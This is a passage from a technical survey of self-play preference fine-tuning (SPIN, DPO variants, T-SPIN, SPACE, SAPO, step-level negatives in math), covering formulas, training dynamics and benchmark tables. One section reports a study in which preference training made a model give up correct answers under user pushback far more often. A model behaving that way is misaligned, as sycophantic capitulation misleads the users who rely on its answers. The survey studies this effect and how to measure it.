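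The studies still disagree about how much the quality of the preferred answers matters. Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred answers were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further added little. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In the tier experiment, better preferred answers added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about one point on GSM8K and IFEval. An average over 11 benchmarks, most of them with right and wrong answers, shows only part of an improvement that an AI judge like AlpacaEval 2's would notice.

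Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier defined by a direction in space. The closer its direction is to the ideal one, the more accurate it is. Training on pairs moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the ideal direction. Training can improve the student if

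$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \cdot (\text{overlap of the student's errors with the teachers' difference})$$

The left side depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is. It shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. The proof also requires training to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors. The claim that errors are unrelated is the proof's weak point for language models, since they often learn from the same text.

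In one of their smaller experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an average of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised the average to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The second run rejected the policy's answer in favor of one that was usually worse, which also happens in SPIN when the target answers are poor. The average fell by only 0.7 points, but a larger gap between the models could make the drop worse.

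A positive gap didn't always improve the policy. When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the preferred answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, training made the policy worse and both answers less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid negatives that were much better than anything it could write. This can't happen in the first steps if the negatives are the policy's own samples, although stale samples can become too weak later.

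### Two authors and their habits

A major family of open language models soon adopted the idea. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes trying to improve the older OLMo 2 preference data by using better models to write the answers. The result was no better, probably because all the answers were now good and the pairs had lost their contrast. The developers got much better results from pairs built to have a clear gap in quality. The final dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model had 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B's answer was preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's, 125,000 pairs of answers from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The two large sets improved different skills. Olmo 3 kept the emphasis on the gap but not the weak preferred answers, since Qwen3-32B is much larger than the model being trained.

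Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a short formula for the style cue in pairs that always come from the same two models. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often the preferred and the rejected model use some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess which answer is preferred with accuracy

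$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If one uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points alone can distinguish chosen from rejected answers with 75% accuracy, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce that accuracy. When many models supply the answers and a judge picks the winner, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes loses, so bullet points become a weaker predictor of which answer was chosen.

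In their experiments, training on answers from one fixed pair of models worked much worse than training on judged answers from a pool of models. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 points on four benchmarks from its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge. When the answers to the same prompts came from fixed pairs of models instead, it lost an average of 0.14 points. Six other models were trained with Qwen3-4B's answers preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. Three got worse, and the rest stayed level or gained much less than they did from the pool. Adding answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models tested.

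This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over 1.5B's matched the original preference data on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. In some of Curci and colleagues' pairs, such as OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-7B, both models were much larger than a 1-billion-parameter policy, a setup in which Geng and colleagues also saw harm. That can't explain every case, because Qwen3-0.6B is smaller than any of the policies. For now, using a fixed pair of models to write the responses looks risky, with results that depend on the models involved. SPIN's pairs also come from two fixed sources, the dataset and the policy, so the formula applies to them too.

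The policy can pick up habits this way that may not be visible in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

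The pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B caused most of the increase. Training on them alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no example of this behavior in the preference data. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those they were asking for a reasonable change.

Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In each of 15 pairs of models, one model wrote the preferred answers and the other wrote the rejected ones. The log of the ratio between their rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This is the same preferred-to-rejected ratio, measured for a single trait. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the rejected answers contributed a large part of it.

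When a developer uses the policy's own answers as rejected examples, the rejected author's rate of giving in is the policy's own rate. Training will probably raise that rate if the author of the chosen answers gives in more often than the policy does, and lower it if that author gives in less often. If the chosen answers come from a model the developer can run, giving both models the same test before training would show which change to expect, which inspecting individual pairs is unlikely to do.

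## Choosing the loss and the number of rounds

Once the pairs are ready, a developer has to choose a loss, set β and decide how many rounds to run. During a round of SPIN, the target answers can become less probable along with the model's own answers. Later rounds can also undo gains from earlier ones.

### How a target can become less probable

In the earlier worked example, the target's log-probability rose by 2 and that of the model's own answer fell by 5, giving a margin of 0.7. The margin and loss would be the same if the target's log-probability fell by 3 and that of the model's own answer fell by 10. But the target would then be about 20 times less probable than at the start of the round, instead of about 7 times more probable.

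Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that pushing the rejected answer toward zero is enough to minimize the loss on a pair, almost regardless of what happens to the preferred answer. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1, which leaves 0.5 for all other texts. The table compares two policies that could result from training:

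| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other texts | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer doubles | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Preferred answer halves | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.52 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although the preferred answer's probability has halved and most of the probability is now on texts outside the pair. Raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.4 to 1 would add only 0.9 to the log of the ratio between the two answers, while cutting the rejected answer's from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 4.6, and further cuts can increase the log ratio without limit. Whole answers are far less probable than in this example, so a target with a log-probability of −120 can still rise a lot. The imbalance matters most for single tokens that already have a high probability.

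This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues, which gives a single best policy for each round, because the theorem assumes unlimited samples. Under that assumption, every answer appears sometimes as the target and sometimes as the model's own, so pushing its probability to zero would eventually raise the loss. A real dataset has one target and one or two negatives per prompt, so a stored negative almost never reappears as a target, and nothing in the data stops training from lowering its probability indefinitely.

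*SPACE* reports that in SPIN's first round, the implicit rewards of both the targets and the model's own answers fell, and the margin between them widened only because the rewards of the model's own answers fell faster.

How bad this is depends on which targets fall. Averaged over the dataset's distribution, the change in a target's log-probability since the start of the round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

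If this average is negative, the policy has moved away from the dataset, the opposite of what SPIN is meant to do. But the targets in the training set are a biased sample, because SFT has already raised their probability and the drop may only reverse that increase. A developer should therefore measure targets that neither SFT nor SPIN has used.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a similar explanation for ordinary DPO. When the preferred answers are samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. In SPIN, this applies exactly to fresh negatives, and roughly to the targets if SFT has already brought the model close to the dataset.

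### Where the probability goes

When both answers in a pair become less probable, other texts must gain probability. Which texts gain it depends on how probable the rejected answer was initially.

For each next token, a language model computes a score for every candidate, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. A gradient step that pushes down one candidate lowers its score in proportion to one minus its probability. The same step raises every other candidate's score in proportion to that candidate's own probability, so the likeliest alternative gets the biggest boost. The table shows one large step of this kind with four candidates:

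| Candidate | Start | After pushing down A | After pushing down D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 45.4% | 70.8% |
| B | 25.0% | 36.2% | 20.8% |
| C | 10.0% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| D | 5.0% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Pushing down the likely candidate A raises the probability of all the others. Pushing down the unlikely candidate D instead frees less than 4 percentage points, but A gains almost 11 because B and C also lose probability. If B were the good answer, the second step would have made it less likely, even though that step only pushed down D.

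*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland (2025) with naming this the squeezing effect. It also reproduces the effect in a simple classifier, so the effect is not specific to DPO or language models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the effect grows late in DPO training, when the rejected answers have already become improbable. At that stage, most responses lost probability much faster than under SFT at the same learning rate. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that also take images, the effect appears when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The weight of such a pair should shrink, but it often stays too large, and at β = 0.1 it shrinks very slowly.

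This is a reason to use the model's own answers as negatives that doesn't depend on their quality. A fresh sample starts out fairly probable, so lowering its probability resembles the step against A. A rejected answer from another model may resemble D from the start. The advantage shrinks during a round as the negatives become less probable, and a negative left over from an earlier round may have lost this advantage before the model trains on it again.

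### Holding the target up

Cho and colleagues compare three changes to the DPO loss that are meant to keep the preferred answer from falling.

One option adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The combined gradient raises that answer with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) + \alpha$, where α is the weight of the SFT term. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, a common choice, the SFT part is at least ten times as large as the DPO part, and its share grows as DPO's weight shrinks. Cho and colleagues found that with α at 0.1 or below, the loss still had DPO's problem. They worry that a large α pulls the policy away from the reference model. This seems less worrying in SPIN, where the policy is supposed to move toward the targets, but a run with α = 1 is close to SFT with a penalty on the model's own answers.

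A second change, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. The penalty is finite unless the preferred answer's probability reaches zero, so training can still outweigh it by pushing the rejected answer's probability closer to zero.

Bounded DPO, their own proposal, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference model's. This average can't fall below a fixed minimum, so once the rejected answer is very improbable, only raising the preferred answer's probability can lower the loss much further. With equal weights and a single training pair, the preferred answer's probability can't fall below half its starting value as long as every step lowers the loss. In the worked pair, the preferred answer's log-probability would fall by at most 0.7 instead of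 3. APO-zero, which scores the two answers separately, addresses the same problem.

### The error from round to round

Recall that, by Theorem 5.4, fully trained rounds converge only if β is above one half. To derive this, let $L_t$ be the log of the odds between two answers under the policy at the start of round $t$, and $L_{\text{data}}$ the same quantity for the dataset. Taking the ratio of the two answers' probabilities in the theorem removes the normalizing constant, and taking logs gives

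$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{1}{\beta}\,(L_{\text{data}} - L_t), \quad \text{so} \quad L_{t+1} - L_{\text{data}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)(L_t - L_{\text{data}})$$

The following figures are calculated from the theorem, not measured in an experiment. They assume that the dataset gives one of two answers 70% of the time and that the policy initially gives that answer 60% of the time.

| β | Error multiplied by | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
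|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.992 | almost 0 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

At β = 0.1, the first round pushes the probability far past its value in the dataset, and the second pushes it much further in the other direction, to below $10^{-15}$. Overshooting can also make targets less probable. After the first round, the average log-probability of a dataset answer has fallen from −0.63 to −1.46, because the 30% of targets that give the other answer have become very improbable.

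Real runs at β = 0.1 stop early, so they don't behave like this. If a round covers only a fraction $s$ of the move that full training would make, it multiplies the error by $1 - s/\beta$. At β = 0.1, the error therefore shrinks as long as $s$ is below 0.2, and a round with $s = 0.1$ lands exactly on the dataset's distribution. The number of epochs and the learning rate thus help set the size of each round's move, a role the theory assigns to β, and a developer who doubles the training time in each round may make a stable procedure unstable.

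Raising β has a similar effect. At β = 5, even a fully trained round closes only a fifth of the gap, so it can't overshoot. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger β as the policy approaches the dataset, so they raised it to 5 in their fourth round. The small gain in that round may therefore partly reflect the settings, although they interpret it as a sign that the model had reached its limit.

### SPIN over five rounds

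In January 2026, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reported an independent run of SPIN over five rounds, alongside a modified method, T-SPIN. Both started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, the same model as the original SPIN experiment, and used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, and the starting model scored 38.56.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
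|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without its historical term | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third round and ended at 40.62. Two epochs of SFT on the same 50,000 examples reached 40.65, and SFT on all 200,000 reached 42.01. After five rounds of sampling and training, SPIN scored about the same as a much simpler method on the same data, and its best round was only half a point higher.

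Not every score fell in the late decline. Between the third and fifth rounds, SPIN's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, rose from 14.5 to 22.9. Its MMLU score fell from 57.7 to 53.6, and its scores on three other tests of knowledge or reasoning fell by 2 to 3 points each. A developer who cares mainly about following instructions might have preferred the fifth round to the third.

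This run may not show SPIN at its best. Each round used only the newest negatives, whereas the original experiment also reused those from the previous round. The SFT results are also odd, because SFT on the full dataset raised the GSM8K score from 25.9 to 42.3, whereas another epoch on the same dataset lowered it slightly in the original experiment. The starting model scored only 2.8 on IFEval, although its base model, Mistral-7B, scored 23.6 in *SPACE*, a paper by many of the same researchers. The test may have used a prompt format that suited the starting model badly, in which case every method could gain by adapting to the format.

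### Why T-SPIN kept improving

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* attributes SPIN's decline to its objective going flat. If the model's answer is identical to the target, the margin is zero for every policy, so any policy is optimal. This is true of a single pair of identical texts, but not of the whole objective when the policy matches the dataset. By Theorem 5.2, leaving the policy unchanged is then optimal, with an average loss of 0.69. A policy that gave a pair a margin of 1 in one order and −1 in the other would average 0.81. Noise and overshooting seem to explain the decline better, since updates near that point are mostly noise when there is only one sample per prompt.

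T-SPIN makes two changes. It adds a third answer to each prompt, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once before the first round. It also drops the reference model, so its loss uses plain log-probabilities:

$$\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big) + \gamma\, \ell\big(\alpha \log \pi(y' \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the target, $y'$ is the current model's answer and $\ell$ is the same logistic loss as in SPIN. The default settings are α = 1 and γ = 0.1. The second, historical term treats the current model's answer as preferred over the initial model's. It still provides a signal when the target and the current answer have become hard to tell apart. This ordering is correct only if the current model writes better answers than the initial one, so if an earlier round made the model worse, the term would reinforce the damage.

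The argument for dropping the reference model is that a model generates text from its probabilities, not from how much they have changed. In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the examples had a target with a higher implicit reward than the model's own answer but a lower log-probability. Some mismatch is expected, because a text sampled from a model is usually more probable under that model than a text from elsewhere. In the worked pair, the log-probability gap was 60 at the start.

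Because of that gap, the first term of T-SPIN's loss starts with a margin of −60 instead of zero, and the pair keeps almost its full weight until the target's log-probability nearly reaches that of the model's answer. Longer texts have lower log-probabilities, so pairs in which the target is much longer than the model's answer will tend to get the most weight.

Dropping the reference model also means that T-SPIN loses SPIN's guarantee that a policy already matching the dataset stays unchanged. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 5.4, fully training on the first term alone at α = 1 gives a policy proportional to $p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$, which is uniform over all texts when $\pi_t$ matches the dataset. As with SPIN at β = 0.1, training rounds must stop well short of the optimum.

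The ablations support both changes. Without the historical term, the model reached 41.79 after five rounds, 1.7 points below full T-SPIN but 1.2 above SPIN. It improved slightly in the last two rounds, while SPIN declined, so removing the reference model may have been enough to prevent the late drop. A version that kept the reference model and all three answers did worse than T-SPIN in every round. Changing α and γ between 0.1 and 1 made little difference.

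T-SPIN's gain of 4.9 points comes mostly from IFEval, which rose from 2.8 to 31.1, and GSM8K, which rose from 25.9 to 40.7. Its lead over SFT on 200,000 examples depends mainly on IFEval, while SFT remained ahead on GSM8K. If the prompt format did lower the starting model's IFEval score, these gains are a poor measure of how much the model's answers improved.

### Scoring each answer separately

*SPACE*, from December 2025, removes the dependence on the gap. Its loss comes from noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples. With one negative per target, the loss is

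$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) - \log \sigma\left(-\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss has separate terms for the target and the model's own answer, so a bigger fall in the model's own answer can't make up for a fall in the target. In the worked pair, the loss starts at 1.39. It drops to 0.13 if the target rises by 2 and the model's own answer falls by 5, but rises to 3.05 if the target falls by 3 and the model's own answer falls by 10. SPIN's loss is the same in both cases. In the experiments, the targets' rewards rose under the new loss.

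This loss reaches its minimum when the model matches the dataset's distribution, regardless of where the round starts. SPIN has the same minimum at β = 1, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding a small β rather than from using separate terms. The new loss also limits how much the model can change in one round. For a 200-token answer, making each token 1.5% more probable raises the log-probability by about 3, which reduces the answer's weight in the gradient to a tenth of its initial value.

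The table gives averages over ten benchmarks for Mistral-7B, which had not gone through SFT and scored 48.42 before training. Some of these benchmarks differ from those in the T-SPIN experiment, so the two papers' averages are not comparable.

| Loss | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Noise-contrastive | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

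SPIN again peaked in the third round and finished almost where it began. Its GSM8K scores over the five rounds were 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. The alternation looks like overshooting, but five scores are too few to be sure. Self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, two other losses that depend on the gap, also finished within a point of the starting score. The noise-contrastive loss gained on more benchmarks than T-SPIN did, including 9 points on TruthfulQA and 5 on ARC, as well as 12 on IFEval and 8 on GSM8K.

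The same experiments compared adding negatives per target with adding rounds. In the first round, one negative per target gave an average of 50.18, three gave 51.25 and seven gave 51.06. By the third round, the three settings were within a tenth of a point of each other. Two rounds with one negative per target took about 8 hours on eight H100 GPUs and reached 51.48, while a single round with seven took more than 18 hours and reached 51.06. At least with this loss, running a second round is a better use of time than generating many negatives from one model.

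### Keeping older models and older pairs

As a simpler remedy, SPIN's original code added the previous round's pairs to the new ones. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* tested this with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, by training low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. It kept the number of pairs fixed and took the negatives either from the latest model alone or half from each of the last two. The scores are averages over the six leaderboard benchmarks.

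| Source of negatives | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Last two models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

The first round had only one model to sample from, so the two runs were effectively repeats. Their averages nearly matched, but their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. By the third round, mixing was ahead by 0.9 points on average, and more than half of that lead came from GSM8K. The improvement is probably real, though repeating each run would make it more convincing.

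Stale negatives are surprisingly helpful, and the formula of Pan and colleagues for arbitrary negatives suggests a reason. In the example with a dataset at 70%, a policy at 60% and β = 0.1, the policy reaches 99.2% after one full round. With negatives from the latest model only, the second round sends it almost to zero. If half of the negatives come from the initial model, the pool gives the answer 79.6% of the time, much closer to the dataset's 70%, and the second round ends at 42%. Mixing thus reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it, because the policy swings back above 99.9% in the fourth round of this calculation.

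The paper's main proposal is to penalize moving away from the initial model as well as from the latest one. This is equivalent to using a blend of the two as the reference model, with probabilities proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{1-\alpha}$. With α below 0.8, the model stayed too close to the initial one and barely improved, so the reported results use α = 0.95. With that setting, the model improved on some MT-Bench categories, mainly humanities and science. In the log-odds calculation, the penalty doesn't reduce overshooting, because it changes the multiplier from $1 - 1/\beta$ to $\alpha - 1/\beta$, or from −9 to −9.05 at β = 0.1. Any benefit must therefore come from its effect on partly trained rounds.

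A third variant draws negatives equally from all earlier models, an approach known in game theory as fictitious play. It improved writing and science answers on MT-Bench but slightly weakened reasoning. The researchers also tried to sample negatives from the blended reference model itself. They couldn't sample from the blend one token at a time, so they had to train another model to approximate it. Using negatives from this approximation made results worse from the second round on.

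*Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces rounds with a continuous process, SAPO. A copy of the policy, whose weights are a moving average of the policy's, generates the rejected responses. These go into a buffer of 2,000 pairs, where new pairs replace the oldest, and each training step samples from the buffer. With the published settings, half of the old average is replaced every two steps, so the copy is never far behind the policy, and most of the staleness must come from the buffer.

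SAPO also builds each negative from the target by cutting it at a random point, having the copy rewrite the next 256 tokens, and appending the rest of the target unchanged. The two answers then share most of their text, as with a teacher's revision, but no teacher is needed. However, the rewritten passage may not fit the text after it, and the policy could learn to detect bad joins instead of bad content.

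The comparison with SPIN used 7,600 multi-turn dialogues. SPIN ran for three or four rounds (its label is "Iter3"), and SAPO for four epochs. These are the results with the DPO loss:

| Model | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 63.95 | 41.43 | 6.80 | 7.22 | 1,200 |
| + SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 | 2,289 |
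| + SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 | 1,833 |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 63.92 | 35.35 | 7.06 | 5.47 | 8,193 |
| + SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 | 6,683 |
| + SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 | 2,789 |

SAPO's advantage over SPIN is modest on Llama and much larger on Mistral, where the starting model wrote extremely long answers and SPIN hardly corrected them. One ablation replaced the buffer and the averaged copy with samples from the current policy. The IFEval score fell from 50.4 to 36.7, while the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 7.45 to 7.49. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of fully on-policy sampling. The ablation used the ORPO loss, which combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected answer and has no reference model, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

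With DPO on Llama, keeping the reference model fixed gave 44.3 on IFEval, periodically replacing it with a copy of the policy gave 47.1, and updating it by moving average gave 48.3. On Mistral, the scores were 41.1, 41.5 and 44.6. The leaderboard averages differed by less than a point. A reference model that follows the policy seems better than one that stays at the SFT stage, which fits the finding that a strong pull toward the initial Gemma model prevented progress.

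Together, these experiments support generating new negatives every round and mixing in some older ones. They don't show which remedy is best, because no two of the papers used the same models, data and benchmarks.

### The ceiling set by fixed targets

Even with these remedies, if SPIN converges, it converges to the dataset's distribution, including the dataset's errors and evasions. Chen and colleagues suggest getting past this limit by using targets that change during training.

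The ceiling applies to where training ends up, but a single round can exceed it. With a small β, the optimum for one round lies past the dataset and exaggerates whatever distinguishes the targets from the model's answers. If that difference is mostly quality, the policy can briefly become better than the targets, much as training on pairs of mediocre answers can improve a good model. If it is mostly style, the policy exaggerates the dataset's style. In either case, the next round uses the same targets and pushes the policy back toward them.

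Once an independent judge prefers the policy's answers to the targets about half the time, another round of SPIN brings little improvement. A more stable loss helps the model get closer to the limit set by the targets but does not raise that limit.

### What to log and when to stop

The margin and the loss can look healthy in a run that is going wrong, so a developer should record the following after every round, and preferably several times within it:

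| Quantity | Healthy sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of held-out targets | Level or rising | A steady fall means the policy is moving away from the dataset |
| Log-probability of the stored negatives | Moderate fall | A steep fall, with the targets falling too, suggests squeezing |
| Log-probability per token of fresh samples | Slow change | A fast rise means the policy is concentrating on a few answers |
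| Margin | Gradual growth | Very fast growth suggests a stylistic cue |
| Average answer length | Moves toward the targets' length | Moving past it suggests overshooting |
| Held-out scores on several skills | Most rise | One skill rises while others fall |

*Gradient-Gated DPO* warns against ranking methods by margin. A method that preserves the probability of the preferred answer and of unrelated texts may be better than one that sharply lowers the probability of the rejected answer, even if it produces a smaller margin.

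Answer length needs to be recorded separately because it can distort the scores. After SPIN, Llama's answers were almost twice as long as before. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.9 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 3.1. Longer answers aren't always a problem, since the targets may be longer than the model's answers, and the Mistral model needed to become much briefer. The targets' average length is therefore a better reference point than the starting model's.

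*SPACE* points out that existing self-play methods fix the number of rounds in advance, which can waste computation or end training too soon. A simple alternative is to save the model after each round, test it on a development set separate from the final benchmarks, and stop when the improvement is smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. The developer then keeps the best saved model, which may not be the last. Because SPIN's scores dipped in the second round and recovered in the third in both re-runs, one bad round is weak evidence that training has peaked. Running one more round with a lower learning rate or a higher β can show whether the dip was an overshoot.

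For plain SPIN, the evidence supports planning for one to three rounds. NVIDIA's developers found no benefit after the first round, and both five-round runs peaked in the third. It makes sense to run two epochs of SFT on the same targets before the first round, since SFT requires no sampling and matched five rounds of SPIN in the T-SPIN experiment.

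## Reasoning, distillation, small datasets, speech and images

It is often unclear whether SPIN's rejected answer is worse when the prompts are general chat instructions, but in mathematics a program can check this. Other tasks differ in how far apart the two answers are, or in how many preferred answers the developer has. The table shows where both answers come from in each case, and whether the researchers also ran SFT on the same preferred answers.

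| Task | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | SFT tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math with a teacher | Right solution from a teacher or the policy | Policy's wrong solution, whole or cut short | Yes |
| Math without a teacher | Policy's right solution | Policy's wrong solution | Yes |
| Distillation from text alone | Teacher's right answer | Policy's wrong answer | Yes |
| Distillation with the teacher's probabilities | Teacher's answer | Policy's answer | Yes |
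| Writing like a particular person | That person's text | Policy's text | Yes |
| Images | Image that people chose | Policy's image | Yes |
| Speech | Recording, or a stronger model's speech | Policy's speech | Not in the main comparisons |

### Wrong solutions in mathematics

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on new problems modeled on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the problems and their solutions. After SFT on these solutions, the policy generated its own solutions, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.

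Two baselines used no negatives. They were SFT on the teachers' solutions and rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on up to four of the policy's own correct solutions per problem, chosen from 100 samples. Rejection fine-tuning worked as well as SFT on twice as many teacher problems. Even with one solution per problem, it beat SFT on the same number of teacher solutions by more than a point. The policy's own solutions were more likely under the base model, which probably made them easier to learn without memorizing.

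Setlur and colleagues then paired correct solutions with complete incorrect ones and trained with DPO. This pairing is close to SPIN's, except that the rejected answer is guaranteed to be wrong. This training did not improve on SFT, and tuning β could not fully prevent the policy from getting worse.

A wrong solution usually isn't wrong from start to finish. It may contain four sound steps before the mistake, and DPO pushes down all of them. The method that worked looks for the step that ruins the solution:

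1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. After each step, have the policy finish the solution several times, and estimate the chance that at least one of five attempts would reach the right answer.
3. Cut the solution off after the first step at which this chance is lowest.
4. Reject the shortened solution and prefer a complete right one.

Checking whether any of five attempts succeeds after a step helps separate fatal mistakes from slips. If a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time, compared with about 10% if a single attempt succeeds only 2% of the time.

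With these negatives, the policy did as well as SFT would have with eight times as many teacher problems. This reduces only the number of problems and solutions needed from the teachers. Finding the fatal step requires a lot of sampling, with several extra completions for every step of every wrong solution. Setlur and colleagues also tried pairing the right and wrong solutions whose texts differed most, which did somewhat better than random pairing but worse than cutting at the fatal step.

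They explain the result with the advantage of a step, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. A step that lowers the chance from 80% to 10% has an advantage of −0.7. They prove that DPO on suitable pairs has the same optimum as a reinforcement learning problem that maximizes the average of

$$\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, \exp(A_i/\beta)$$

where $y_i$ is step $i$ of a solution and $A_i$ its advantage. The proof requires the two solutions in a pair to share their opening steps and differ only in the next one. In the main experiments, the preferred solution is complete and need not share any steps with the rejected one. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but doesn't directly describe the method behind the eightfold gain.

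A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps either. In one example, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, and her family gives her another $45. The policy correctly answered that she needs $5 more, but its solution included a stray step that gave the total she needs as 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts this solution, and SFT then trains the policy to write the stray step. When Setlur and colleagues inserted more such steps into correct solutions, rejection fine-tuning on those solutions produced a worse model than the SFT model that had generated them. Further training with step-level negatives raised the damaged model's accuracy by more than 6%. On MATH, they also truncated correct solutions at a stray step and used the truncated solutions as extra negatives, which reduced errors at every dataset size.

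The amount of prior SFT also mattered, at least in a toy task where the model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Step-level negatives helped when the starting model had too little SFT or when SFT was stopped at the best point. They gave no benefit when the model had memorized its training examples, because its estimated chance of success was then high at every step and no step stood out as critical. This is a reason not to run SFT for many epochs before using the policy's answers as negatives.

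### Learning without a teacher's solutions

When a program can check the answers, the policy can supply the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. Negative-aware fine-tuning (*NFT*; Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write several solutions to each problem and trains it on both the right and the wrong ones.

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability $c$. Its distribution over solutions is then a mixture of right ones and wrong ones:

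$$\pi_{\text{old}} = c\,\pi^{+} + (1-c)\,\pi^{-}$$

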